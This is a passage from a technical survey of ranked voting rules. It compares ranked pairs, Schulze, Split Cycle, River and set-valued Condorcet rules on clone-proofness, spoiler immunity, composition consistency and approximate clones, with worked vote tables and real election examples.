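Ranked pairs can elect a different candidate from the Schulze method. In the 21-voter example, it locks in d over b, c over b and a over c, skips b over a, locks in c over d, and skips d over a, which gives the ranking a, c, d, b. Electing a overrules b's majority of 5 over a, while electing d, the Schulze winner, overrules only c's majority of 3 over d. As a full ranking, however, the ranked pairs result is better by the same standard. Both rankings overrule b's majority over a, but the Schulze ranking also overrules a majority of 3, while the ranked pairs ranking also overrules a majority of only 1.

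The Schulze ranking is also less stable. If b, who comes last, withdraws, the winner changes from d to a, because a beats c by 7, c beats d by 3 and d beats a by 1. The method therefore fails Young's local independence condition. Ranked pairs keeps the remaining three in the order a, c, d. It is therefore better when people will use the whole ranking, while the Schulze method is simpler when margins tie.

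### Split Cycle and spoilers

Holliday and Pacuit object to the Schulze method's use of indirect wins to rule candidates out. In their view, one candidate should eliminate another only by beating them head to head. Their own method, Split Cycle, works as follows:

1. In every majority cycle, mark the majority with the smallest margin.
2. Discard all the marked majorities. The rest count as defeats.
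3. Every undefeated candidate wins.

Equivalently, x defeats y if x's direct margin over y is greater than the strength of the strongest path from y back to x. In the 21-voter example, the cycles remove the wins of b over a, d over a and c over d. Only b and c are then defeated, so a and d tie. The Schulze method excludes a because d's path to a through b has strength 5, while a's path to d has strength 3. Split Cycle considers only d's direct win over a, and its margin of 1 is less than 3, so d does not defeat a.

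The Schulze winner and the ranked pairs winner are always among the Split Cycle winners. If x defeats y under Split Cycle, x's direct win is a stronger path than any path from y back to x, so the Schulze method also ranks x above y. Ranked pairs does too, because it overrules a majority only when a chain of majorities at least as large leads from y back to x.

The Schulze method is clone-proof because deleting a clone doesn't change the margins between the remaining candidates or the strength of the strongest paths between outsiders and the remaining clones. The remaining defeats also cannot form a cycle, because the method discards the smallest majority in every cycle.

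Split Cycle also protects against some spoilers that are not clones. It satisfies *immunity to spoilers*, which requires that if x would win without y in the race and x beats y head to head, then x is still among the winners when y runs and loses. Instant-runoff voting fails this test in the simplified Burlington election, where the Democrat loses but would have won without the Republican, who is not a clone of any other candidate. Condorcet methods can fail it only when there is no Condorcet winner.

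The Schulze method fails the test with these margins:

| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over c | 20 |
| c over b | 18 |
| b over a | 16 |
| d over e | 14 |
| e over b | 12 |
| c over e | 10 |
| a over e | 8 |
| a over d | 6 |
| c over d | 4 |
| d over b | 2 |

Without e, a wins, because the path from a to d has strength 6 and the only path back, through b, has strength 2. When e runs, d gains a path to a through e and then b, with strength 12, and d wins. So e makes a lose, even though a beats e and e does not win. Split Cycle returns both a and d.

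Ranked pairs elects a here with or without e, but Holliday and Pacuit show that it fails elsewhere. In their example the majorities, from largest to smallest, are c over e, e over b, a over b, b over c, c over d, d over a, e over d, a over e, d over b and c over a. Without e, ranked pairs locks in a over b, b over c and c over d, so a wins. With e, it skips b over c because it has already locked in c over e and e over b, and c wins.

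Split Cycle passes because a new candidate can add paths but cannot remove any. Any path back that protected x from defeat still does, and the newcomer cannot defeat x without a majority over x. So x remains a winner even if the newcomer also wins. Holliday and Pacuit call this stronger property stability for winners.

The protection is limited. In the example with ten margins, a goes from being the sole winner to tying with d. An equal lottery between them would elect d half the time, so e can still cause a to lose. More voters would not remove such ties, because they occur even when all the margins differ.

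In simulations with seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, Split Cycle returned several winners in only about 1% more of the elections than the Schulze method did. Holliday and Pacuit also examined elections with seven candidates and 9 to 1,001 voters in which the Schulze method returned fewer winners than Split Cycle. The Schulze method violated stability for winners in more than half of these elections. In a smaller set of simulations, the corresponding share for ranked pairs was about 85%. The two older methods therefore often violate this property when they are more decisive than Split Cycle.

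Split Cycle also guarantees that adding a ballot that ranks x first never removes x from the winners. The new ballot lowers each rival's margin over x by one and weakens x's strongest path back to that rival by at most one, so it cannot create a defeat. The Schulze method and ranked pairs lack this guarantee.

### River and inferior copies

A party that wants to manipulate an election need not nominate an exact clone. It can propose a version of an existing option that everyone considers worse. A candidate is *Pareto-dominated* if every voter ranks some particular rival higher, and *independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives* requires that deleting such a candidate never change the winners. These 13 voters show how ranked pairs fails:

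| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 2 | b, c, d, a |
| 5 | d, b, a, c |
| 2 | c, d, b, a |

Every voter prefers b to a, but the two are not clones because two of the 13 voters do not rank them next to each other. Without a, b beats c by 9, c beats d by 3 and d beats b by 1, and ranked pairs elects b. When a runs, d beats a by 5 and a beats c by 5. Ranked pairs locks in both of these majorities, must then skip c over d, and elects d. Split Cycle elects only b without a, but returns both b and d when a runs.

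*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) presents a method that avoids this. Heitzig first described River on a mailing list in 2004. It works like ranked pairs, except that it also skips a majority if the loser already has a locked-in defeat. Every candidate except the winner therefore ends up with exactly one defeat, and these defeats form a tree with the winner at the root.

With the 13 voters, River locks in b over a and b over c. It skips d over a and a over c, because a and c each already have a locked-in defeat. It then locks in c over d and skips d over b, because that would close a cycle. So b wins, as it does without a.

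This works for any dominated candidate when no other margins are equal. If everyone ranks y above x, River locks in that unanimous majority first, so x loses immediately and its other defeats have no effect. Its wins have no effect either. If x beats z, then y beats z by more, so River considers y's win first. If River locks in y's win, or skips it because z already has a defeat, it must then skip x's win because z has already lost. If River skips y's win because a chain of defeats leads from z to y, that chain continues to x and blocks x's win too. When margins tie, the tie-break must put y's win over z ahead of x's. Ordering the ties by any one voter's ballot does this, because every voter ranks y above x.

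Döring and colleagues show, in examples with at most five candidates, that Split Cycle, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all lack this property, unlike River. River is clone-proof, as they are, and its winner is always a Split Cycle winner but can differ from the ranked pairs winner. In the 21-voter election, River skips c over b because b has already lost to d. It can then lock in b over a, which ranked pairs had to skip, and it elects d instead of a.

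River is not immune to spoilers. In Holliday and Pacuit's example for ranked pairs, it too switches from a to c when e joins. River also lacks the Schulze method's guarantee that the winner comes from a group whose worst defeat by an outside candidate is as small as possible. *The Schulze Method of Voting* shows that no method can have both this guarantee and independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives, which River satisfies.

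The tree makes River easy to check by hand. Döring and colleagues applied River and ranked pairs to the 2004 results of the American League's 14 baseball teams. Three of the teams lost 9, 12 and 13 of their pairwise comparisons. Ranked pairs keeps all of these defeats, while River keeps only one per team.

The simpler structure also allows a fast search for all possible winners when there are ties, which ranked pairs lacks. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2024) introduced the search algorithm. It first collects the majorities that could appear in some River tree. For each candidate, it then builds a tree of strongest paths from that candidate and puts the tree's majorities ahead of others with the same margin. The candidate can win under some tie-break exactly when River elects it with this order. Malanowski also reduced the time for a single River run with n candidates from the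 order of n⁴ to n² log n. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, written with two thesis advisers, followed in 2025.

River also avoids the clone failure in the nine-voter example that refuted Tideman's conjecture about ties. In that example, ranked pairs could elect a only by using a different clone in each of two chains. River can lock in a over d first and ignore c's equal majority over d, so b alone can be used in both chains and a can win with or without the clone b′. This one example doesn't prove that River is clone-proof under every tie-break.

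### Rules that return a set

Some older Condorcet rules are clone-proof because they use less information. They ignore the size of each majority and often leave several winners.

A candidate belongs to the Smith set if a chain leads from that candidate to every other one, in which each candidate beats or ties the next. The Schwartz set, which Tideman calls GOCHA, allows only chains of strict wins. It excludes a candidate x if some candidate y has such a chain to x but x has none to y. The two sets differ only when some head-to-head contests are tied. Both are clone-proof for the same reason as the Schulze method: a single clone can replace any stretch of a chain that runs through several clones.

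These sets can be too large. In the 13-voter profile, b beats a, a beats c, c beats d, and d beats b. Both sets therefore contain all four candidates, including a, even though every voter ranks a below b.

The uncovered set is usually smaller, but its clone-proofness depends on how it treats tied contests. Say that y *covers* x if every candidate who beats y also beats x. In the version that goes back to Donald Gillies, x drops out if some y both covers and beats x. In Peter Fishburn's version, x drops out if some y covers x and x does not cover y. The two versions agree when no contest is tied.

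Holliday and Pacuit report that Gillies's version is clone-proof and Fishburn's is not. Fishburn's version fails in a small example with three clones, where e beats d, d beats f and f beats e. Two voters rank the clones e, d, f, two rank them d, f, e, and two rank them f, e, d. In each pair, one voter puts an outsider b on top and the other puts b at the bottom, so b ties with every clone. Nobody beats b, but each clone loses to another clone, so under Fishburn's version b covers all three and wins alone. If f withdraws, nobody beats e, and e wins alongside b. Gillies's version elects all four candidates before f withdraws, and b and e afterward. Fishburn's version has the same weakness as minimax, because it penalizes clones for losing to one another.

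The sets differ greatly in size. Holliday and Pacuit estimated the average number of winners in random elections with very many voters:

| Candidates | Split Cycle | Copeland | Uncovered set | Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 2.46 | 4.68 |
| 30 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 6.82 | 22.94 |

With 30 candidates, the Smith set typically contains most of them, so it is more useful as a first step than as a complete method. *Alternative-Smith* eliminates everyone outside the Smith set, then eliminates the remaining candidate with the fewest first places, and repeats both steps until one candidate is left.

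Alternative-Smith is clone-proof because both of its steps are. The first step keeps only the Smith set, which includes either all the clones or none of them if it includes any non-clone. The second eliminates a candidate as in instant-runoff voting, which is also clone-proof.

However, Alternative-Smith inherits from instant-runoff voting the fault that a candidate can lose because some voters ranked it higher. Suppose 6 voters rank a, b, c, another 6 rank b, c, a, and 5 rank c, a, b. All three candidates are in the Smith set. Candidate c has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and a beats b by 11 to 6. If two of the b, c, a voters move a from last place to first, b is eliminated instead, and c beats a by 9 to 8. Under ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle or River, ranking a winner higher cannot make it lose.

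### The methods side by side

The table covers the Condorcet methods discussed so far. Its single-winner column describes elections with many voters and a majority cycle, since every method here returns one winner when a Condorcet winner exists.

| Method | Clone-proof | Anonymous | Usually one winner | Fast to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | no, but safe against pairs of clones | yes | yes | yes |
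| Young's rule, with fractional ballots | no, but safe against pairs of clones | yes | yes | yes |
| Copeland | no | yes | no | yes |
| Black | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nanson | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Simplified Dodgson | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Kemeny | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs, every possible tie-break | except in some ties | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs, one voter's ballot breaks ties | yes | no | yes | yes |
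| Ranked pairs, union over all voters' ballots | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes, but less often with many candidates | yes |
| River, every possible tie-break | yes, except perhaps in ties | yes | yes | yes |
| Alternative-Smith | yes | yes | yes | yes, ties aside |
| Smith set | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Schwartz set | yes | yes | no | yes |
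| Uncovered set, Gillies's version | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Uncovered set, Fishburn's version | except in some ties | yes | no | yes |

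## Which of the clones should win

Clone-proofness protects a clone set as a whole, but it does not say which member should win. Take the 12-voter cycle with two versions of a again, and suppose that the four voters who rank b first now prefer a2 to a1:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Without a1, instant-runoff voting would elect a2. With both in the race, it eliminates a2 first, and a1 wins. Clone-proofness allows this, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer a2 to a1. Seven of those nine rank b or c first, so instant-runoff voting eliminates a2 without counting their preference between the clones.

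### First the set, then the member

In 1996 Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier introduced a stricter condition, *composition consistency*. It compares a single count of all the candidates with a count in two stages:

1. Divide the candidates into groups, each of which is a clone set or a single candidate. Treat each group as one candidate and apply the rule.
2. Within each winning group, delete everyone else from the ballots and apply the rule again.

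A neutral rule is composition-consistent if both counts give the same winners for every such division. In symbols, with s|K for the profile s reduced to the members of K,

V(A, s) = the union of V(K, s|K) over all winning groups K.

In the example, instant-runoff voting elects the group of a1 and a2 when they are treated as one candidate, and then elects a2 over a1 by 9 to 3. A single count with all the candidates listed separately elects a1, so the rule is not composition-consistent.

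Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies clone-proofness. If one clone set is grouped and every other candidate is left single, deleting a clone from the set changes only the group's name in the first stage, so the same groups win. The deletion therefore affects neither whether the set wins nor which outsiders win. The converse is false, because instant-runoff voting is clone-proof but not composition-consistent.

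Under a composition-consistent rule, the same candidate wins whether the ballot lists all of a party's candidates or only the party's name, with a second vote among its candidates if the party wins. This holds only if the whole electorate takes part in the second vote. The five voters who rank the clones first prefer a1 by 3 to 2, so a primary among them alone would choose a1. Anyone who thinks a party's own supporters should pick its candidate has a reason to reject composition consistency.

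### Paths that run through outsiders

The Schulze method and Split Cycle both elect a2 in the 12-voter example, but they fail in another example from Berker and colleagues, with 15 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | b, c, a, d |
| 5 | d, c, b, a |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | a, d, c, b |

Here b and c are clones, and b beats c 8 to 7. Both clones beat a by 7 votes, a beats d by 5, and d beats both clones by 3. If the clones count as one candidate, that candidate wins under either method, because d's majority over it is the narrowest in the cycle. Between the two clones alone, b wins. Composition consistency therefore requires b to be the only winner.

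When all four candidates run, both methods return a tie between b and c. The strongest path from b to c goes through a and d and has a strength of 3, while b's direct win over c has a margin of only 1. The strongest path from c to b also goes through a and d with a strength of 3, so the Schulze method ranks the clones equally. Split Cycle discards b's win over c because it is the smallest majority in the cycle b, c, a, d.

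With two clones, this fault can produce a tie but cannot make the less popular clone the only winner. Any indirect path through candidates outside the clone group is equally strong in both directions, so the direct majority either decides the comparison or has no effect. The fault also requires a majority cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate's group beats every other group and the candidate beats the rest of the group, so every Condorcet method gives the same result whether it runs in one stage or two.

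### Which rules pass

Ranked pairs elects b in the 15-voter example. It locks in the clones' wins over a and a's win over d, skips d's wins over the clones, and then locks in b over c. Berker and colleagues prove that ranked pairs is composition-consistent when one fixed voter's ballot breaks ties. With that tie-break, the method ranks the blocks of clones independently of how it orders the members within each block, even when margins are equal.

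The version that combines the winners over all voters' ballots fails. If one voter ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a, it returns a and c. But a and b are clones, their group ties with c, and a ties with b inside the group, so all three should win. Drawing the tie-breaking voter at random fails the matching test for probabilities. A single draw gives a and c a one-half chance each, but separate draws to choose first between the group and c, and then between a and b, would give b a one-quarter chance.

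Gillies's version of the uncovered set passes. A candidate outside the clone group beats either all the clones or none of them. A clone therefore drops out only if another clone covers and beats it within the group, or if another group covers and beats its whole group. In the 12-voter example, a2 beats a1, and c, the only candidate who beats a2, also beats a1. So a1 drops out, and a2, b and c remain. The Smith and Schwartz sets keep all four candidates, so they fail. Alternative-Smith fails because it eliminates a2 first, as instant-runoff voting does.

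Neither of the two rules that pass is ideal for choosing one winner. Ranked pairs needs a privileged voter, and Gillies's uncovered set has a single member only when there is a Condorcet winner.

### Maximal lotteries

A rule can also give each candidate a probability of winning. Fishburn proposed such a rule in 1984, under the name *maximal lotteries*. A lottery p is maximal if, for every candidate y,

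Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all candidates x. A winner drawn from this lottery would, on average, have a margin of at least zero against any challenger. The rule amounts to a game in which two players each name a candidate and the payoff is the margin between them. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that an optimal strategy exists, and that strategy is a maximal lottery.

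In the 12-voter example, the maximal lottery picks a2 with probability 1/2, c with probability 1/3 and b with probability 1/6. Its expected margin against b, for instance, is 1/2 × 4 + 1/3 × (−6) = 0. It never picks a1, because a2 beats a1. If a1 withdraws, the probabilities stay the same, and if a2 withdraws, a1 gets a2's probability of 1/2.

A lottery method is composition-consistent if each clone's probability of winning equals its group's probability multiplied by the probability the clone would have if only the group ran. Random ballot, which elects the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot, is clone-proof but not composition-consistent. It gives the two clones a combined probability of 5/12, and a1 gets three fifths of that, but a1 would have only a 1/4 probability of winning if the clones ran alone.

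Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both composition consistency and *population consistency*, given a few basic conditions such as continuity. Population consistency, a slightly weaker form of reinforcement for lotteries, requires that if two groups of voters would each accept a lottery, they also accept it together. No deterministic rule satisfies both. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended the theorem from proportions of voters to electorates of a definite size. They also showed that, for deterministic rules, population consistency conflicts even with ordinary clone-proofness.

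The result is a strong argument for maximal lotteries if one accepts chance as a way to decide. When there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins with certainty. Brandl and colleagues report that in simulations with up to 30 candidates, fewer than four, on average, had any chance of winning. They concede that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, and suggest using it for frequent, minor decisions such as where coworkers should have lunch. The probabilities can also be used as shares of a budget or of time, which removes chance from the outcome.

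The candidate most likely to win is not always the one that other Condorcet methods elect. In the 15-voter example, d wins with probability 7/15, b with probability 1/3 and a with probability 1/5, but ranked pairs elects b.

The *essential set* is an option for those who want neither a lottery nor a privileged voter. It contains every candidate with a positive probability in some maximal lottery, and Brandl and Brandt note that it is also composition-consistent. Like the uncovered set, it usually returns several winners when there is a cycle.

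### A repair for any neutral rule

Berker and colleagues found a way to make any neutral rule composition-consistent. It applies the two-stage count to every clone set on the ballots, including sets inside other sets. A *PQ-tree*, a data structure from computer science, arranges the sets in a tree, even if some of them overlap. The whole field is the root, single candidates are the leaves, and the groups in between are of two kinds:

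- In a *P-node*, no combination of the subgroups is a clone set, apart from the whole node.
- In a *Q-node*, every voter ranks the subgroups in one fixed order or its exact reverse, so any run of neighbouring subgroups is a clone set.

Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c, d and another ranks d, c, a, b. The clone sets are {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, b, c}, and the last two overlap. The root of the tree is a Q-node with three subgroups in the order {a, b}, c, d, and {a, b} splits into a and b.

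The repaired rule starts at the root and works down:

1. At a P-node, it applies the original rule to the subgroups, as if each were one candidate, and continues with the winners.
2. At a Q-node, it applies the rule only to the first two subgroups. If the first wins, it continues with the first subgroup in the order. If the second wins, it continues with the last. If they tie, it continues with all of them.
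3. A candidate whom it reaches at a leaf is a winner.

Comparing two subgroups is enough at a Q-node because the voters split the same way over every pair. If a majority prefers the first subgroup to the second, the same majority prefers the first to all the others. If a majority prefers the second to the first, that majority prefers the last subgroup to all the others.

With this repair, instant-runoff voting elects a2 in the 12-voter example, and the Schulze method elects b in the 15-voter example. The repair does not change a rule that is already composition-consistent, or the result of any rule when the ballots contain no clones. It preserves anonymity and the election of Condorcet winners. If the original rule always elects someone from the Smith set, or always returns a single winner, so does the repaired rule.

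The extra computation is modest. Building the tree takes time at most proportional to the number of voters times the cube of the number of candidates. The original rule then runs at most once per group, on no more candidates than the largest P-node has subgroups. The repair can therefore speed up a slow rule, such as ranked pairs with every possible tie-break, if the candidates divide into small groups.

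However, the repair can make a winner lose because a voter ranked that candidate higher. Berker and colleagues show this with plurality and 11 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 4 | a3, a1, a2, b |
| 2 | a2, a3, a1, b |
| 3 | b, a1, a2, a3 |

The three clones together beat b by 8 first places to 3. Among the clones alone, a1 wins with 5 first places, against 4 for a3 and 2 for a2. If one of b's three supporters moves a1 to the top and ranks a1, b, a2, a3, that ballot separates the clones. The repaired rule then becomes ordinary plurality, and a3 wins with 4 first places to a1's 3. Under plurality itself, gaining support in this way never turns a winner into a loser.

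The repair can also make a rule's result depend on a candidate who loses to every other candidate. Suppose the 15-voter example has another candidate, z, whom 13 voters rank last and two rank between b and c. All the others beat z, but b and c are no longer clones, so the repaired Schulze method goes back to a tie between them. The unrepaired method ignores candidates outside the Smith set, such as z.

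Tideman objected to merging clones because a few ballots can decide whether the merger happens, and his objection applies here too. Berker and colleagues reply that the repaired rules keep weaker versions of the lost properties, which cover only changes that leave the clone sets intact. They argue that if clone sets reflect real similarity between candidates, realistic changes would not break them up. But a large electorate could realistically include one eccentric ballot that breaks up a clone set. The repair is more useful when there are few voters and copies are easy to make, as when a search service combines the rankings of several search engines and someone duplicates a web page.

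### Making it obvious that running is safe

Under a clone-proof rule, running is a dominant strategy for candidates who prefer winners closer to themselves, but they may not believe that it is. *Obvious Independence of Clones* adds that even a candidate who understands the rule may withdraw for fear that voters will blame them for a defeat.

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, judged from the moment of choice. In an auction with a rising price, a bidder does best to stay in while the price is below what the item is worth to them, and can see this without predicting what others will do. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is dominant but not obviously dominant.

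Running is not an obviously dominant strategy under instant-runoff voting if all candidates decide at once whether to run. In the 12-voter example, the worst outcome for a1 from running is that b withdraws and c wins with 7 first-place votes. The best outcome from staying out is that a2 wins, which a1 prefers to a win by c.

The tree lets the organiser wait to ask candidates whether they are running. The voters first rank everyone who might run. At the root, the organiser asks only b and c, because a1 and a2 belong to a smaller group. If that group wins, the organiser asks a1 and a2, and one of them then wins if either says yes. The worst outcome for a1 after saying yes is that a2 wins, which is also the best outcome a1 could get by saying no.

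Berker and colleagues prove that running is obviously dominant for every candidate under any neutral rule that operates this way. At a P-node, the other possible winners are equally distant from the candidate. At a Q-node, the organiser asks a candidate only when a yes would make that candidate win. If everyone in a group says no, the count returns to the level above and continues without the group.

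A candidate can also check part of the organiser's conduct against the result. The organiser needs to promise only that, if the candidate runs, the winner will come from the smallest clone set that contains the candidate. But under this procedure, voters are asked to rank people who may not run.

### Whole rankings

Composition consistency requires a ranking rule to rank the groups of clones and then replace each group with the ranking of its members. Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous ranking rule can do this for every profile, even if it may return several tied rankings.

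The proof needs only two voters, one of whom ranks a, b, c and the other c, b, a. Composition consistency presupposes neutrality, so a rule that treats the voters alike must return both orders whenever two groups or candidates split the voters evenly. The two ways of grouping the candidates then give different results:

| Clone set | Rankings the rule must return |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | abc, bac, cab, cba |
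| {b, c} | abc, acb, bca, cba |

The first grouping never puts c in the middle and the second never puts a there, so no rule can return both lists. Voting rules avoid the contradiction because the first-place candidates in both lists are a, b and c.

One solution is to let a particular voter's ballot break ties. Ranked pairs with this tie-breaker is composition-consistent for whole rankings too. Berker and colleagues construct another example from instant-runoff voting with the same tie-breaker. They first define a rule that repeatedly eliminates whoever would win the instant-runoff count if every ballot were reversed. This rule is composition-consistent for its winner but not for its full ranking. Applying the same construction to this rule produces another that is composition-consistent for both.

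The other way to avoid the contradiction is to have an odd number of voters. The contradiction comes from a Q-node whose two directions have equal support, which cannot happen with an odd number of complete rankings. If a third voter ranks a, b, c, the majority order is a, b, c, and both groupings produce it. Berker and colleagues outline a version of their repair for this case, in which each Q-node keeps its subgroups in the order most voters prefer.

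## Candidates that are almost clones

Exact clones are rare in large electorates, even among candidates of the same party, and clone-proofness guarantees nothing about candidates who are almost clones. Delemazure studied *approximate clones*, candidates whom most voters rank next to each other. He proved that the best-known clone-proof rules can fail no matter how few voters rank another candidate between the two, but found that these rules usually behave well in real votes.

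### Two measures of nearness

The first measure, α, is the share of voters who rank somebody between the two candidates. Deleting these voters would make the two exact clones. The second, β, is the average number of candidates that voters rank between the two, which is also the average number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed per voter to bring them together. Both measures are zero for exact clones. With three candidates, α and β are always equal, since only one candidate can be ranked between the other two.

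In larger fields they can disagree, as in this profile of 10 voters and 100 candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a2, a1, a3, …, a100 |
| 4 | a1, a2, a3, …, a100 |
| 1 | a1, a3, a100, …, a2 |

Only the last voter separates a1 and a2, so α is 0.1, but that voter puts 98 candidates between them, so β is 9.8. Four voters separate a1 and a3, so α is 0.4. Each of those voters puts only a2 between the two candidates, so β is also 0.4. Thus a2 is closer to a1 than a3 is when measured by α, but much farther away when measured by β.

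Some candidates will be ranked close together in any profile. A ballot with m candidates has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, of which m − 1 are adjacent, so α averages (m − 2)/m over all pairs. With four candidates, that average is 1/2, so there is always at least one pair that half or more of the voters rank next to each other. The average of β over all pairs is (m − 2)/3.

### The impossibility

The obvious extension of clone-proofness applies its two conditions to every pair whose α is below some limit. Deleting either candidate must then change neither whether the pair wins nor which outsiders win. Delemazure proved that no rule can meet this full condition, for any limit above zero, if it follows the majority when only two candidates run. His profile, here with 1,001 voters, needs only three candidates:

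| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 500 | a, b, c |
| 500 | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Candidates b and c are exact clones. One voter separates a and b, so their α is about 0.001. Candidate a beats both rivals by 501 to 500, and c beats b by the same score. Each possible winner leads to a contradiction:

- If a wins and then withdraws, b must win. But c beats b.
- If b wins and then withdraws, c must win. But a beats c.
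- If c wins and then withdraws, b must win. But a beats b.

Larger groups in place of the two 500s make α as small as we like, and β is equal to it.

A Condorcet method elects a here, so it fails only because b does not win when a is removed. Delemazure concedes that requiring b to win may be too demanding, since a voter who ranks others between two candidates may put one first and the other last.

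Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives had the same pattern. Two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, ran against a Democrat, Mary Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) tabulate the ballots in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*. Of the 132,273 voters who ranked at least two of the three, about 14% put Peltola between the Republicans. Head to head, Begich beat Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, while Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Instant-runoff voting eliminated Begich first and elected Peltola.

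Instant-runoff voting fails the full condition here because Begich would have won if Palin had not run. A Condorcet method elects Begich but also fails, because Peltola, whom a majority prefers to Palin, would win without him. The instant-runoff failure is more serious because it makes Palin a spoiler. Under a Condorcet method, only the winner's withdrawal would change the result.

### A weaker condition

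Delemazure therefore also considers a weak condition, which requires only that at least one of the two candidates can withdraw without changing whether the pair wins or which outsiders win. This rules out mutual spoiling, which happened in Tideman's class, but allows one-way spoiling. Instant-runoff voting meets this condition in Alaska because Peltola still wins if Begich withdraws.

With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze fail even the weak condition, however small α or β is. This version of the example for ranked pairs and Schulze has 1,000 voters:

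| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 494 | d, a, b, c |
| 487 | c, a, b, d |
| 10 | b, c, a, d |
| 4 | d, c, a, b |
| 3 | c, a, d, b |
| 2 | a, b, d, c |

Thirteen voters rank another candidate between a and b, so α is 0.013. Candidate a beats b by 980, b beats c by 12, c beats a by 8, a beats d by 4, and d beats b by 2, while c and d tie. Both methods elect a, because the path from a through b to c is stronger than c's direct win over a. Neither a nor b wins unless both run, since removing b breaks that path and elects c, while removing a elects d, who beats b.

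The example for instant-runoff voting has 1,001 voters, four of whom rank d between a and b. Candidates a and b have 251 first places each, c has 250 and d has 249. The count eliminates d first, and a eventually wins. If either a or b withdraws, two of those four ballots pass to d, who then has 251 votes. The count now eliminates c first instead, c's votes go to d, and d wins 501 to 500.

It remains open whether any sensible rule can pass with four or more candidates. Delemazure suggests looking at lotteries and requiring only that a withdrawal change the chances of winning by at most some function of α. Random ballot meets such a requirement. If x withdraws, an outsider gains only from ballots that rank x first and the outsider second. Those voters separate x from its approximate clone, so the outsiders' combined chance of winning rises by at most α.

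Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, varies a different part of the definition, the share of voters who prefer the original to its copy. Every voter ranks the two next to each other, and among voters who rank the original candidates the same way, a fixed share p puts the original above the copy. Scoring rules award points for each place on a ballot, and Goto looks for those whose choice among the original candidates never changes when a copy enters. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, and the rule must handle four or more candidates, the only such rule gives every candidate the same score. If p is 1, plurality also qualifies, because everyone ranks the copy just below the original and so the copy gets no first places.

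### Where the weak condition holds

With three candidates, ranked pairs and Schulze meet the weak condition for every α if they return a single winner. If there is no majority cycle, a losing member of the pair can withdraw safely.

*BallotRank* describes a cycle in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Ranked pairs and Schulze both elect Hutchinson. If we treat Resnick and Manigo as the near-clones, Manigo can withdraw without changing the winner, because Hutchinson beats Resnick, but Resnick's withdrawal would make Manigo the winner. If we instead treat Hutchinson and Resnick as the near-clones, Hutchinson can withdraw and the pair still wins, because Resnick beats Manigo.

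The same argument covers larger fields if no head-to-head contest is tied and the Smith set has at most three members. It applies to any rule that always elects someone from the Smith set and ignores everyone outside it, as ranked pairs, Schulze, Copeland and Kemeny do. When there is a Condorcet winner, every Condorcet method passes, including minimax, because a losing member of the pair can always be removed without changing the winner. These conditions are common in public elections. *BallotRank* found a Condorcet winner in all 328 Australian elections it examined.

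However, this is weak evidence for clone-proofness, because Copeland and Kemeny are not clone-proof and the result holds even for two candidates whom no voter ranks next to each other. Delemazure describes the three-candidate result as closer to independence of losers than to a result about approximate clones.

Nearness matters for instant-runoff voting. With three candidates and a single winner, the method passes if α is at most one third, but it can fail above that. If the count eliminates a member of the pair first, that candidate could have withdrawn without changing the result. Otherwise it eliminates the outsider first, so at most a third of the voters rank the outsider first. At most another third rank the outsider between the pair, and everyone else ranks the outsider last. So one member of the pair is ahead of the outsider on at least half of all ballots and, barring an exact tie,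 wins if the other member withdraws.

### Failures need close elections

Clone-proofness is less fragile than the impossibility results make it look. They hold for arbitrarily small α, but when α is very small, a clone-proof rule can fail only in a very close election.

Suppose x and y are approximate clones. On each ballot that separates them, we can move y next to x and keep everyone else in the same order. This makes x and y exact clones, so under a clone-proof rule, removing y from the altered election doesn't change which other candidates win or whether one of the pair wins. Without y, the altered ballots are identical to the original ones. So if removing y from the original election changes the result in either of these ways, moving y on those few ballots must also change it.

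A clone-proof rule fails on two near-clones only when the voters who separate them could have changed the result by moving one candidate on their ballots. In the 1,000-voter example, 13 voters separate a and b, and every margin except a's over b is at most 12. Plurality can fail even with exact clones. If 40% of voters support an outsider and two clones split the other 60% equally, the outsider wins by 10 percentage points, although either clone alone would have won by 20.

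Minimax has the same protection as the clone-proof rules here, because it is safe against exact clones that come in pairs.

### Approximate clones in real votes

Delemazure tested four rules on three sets of rankings.

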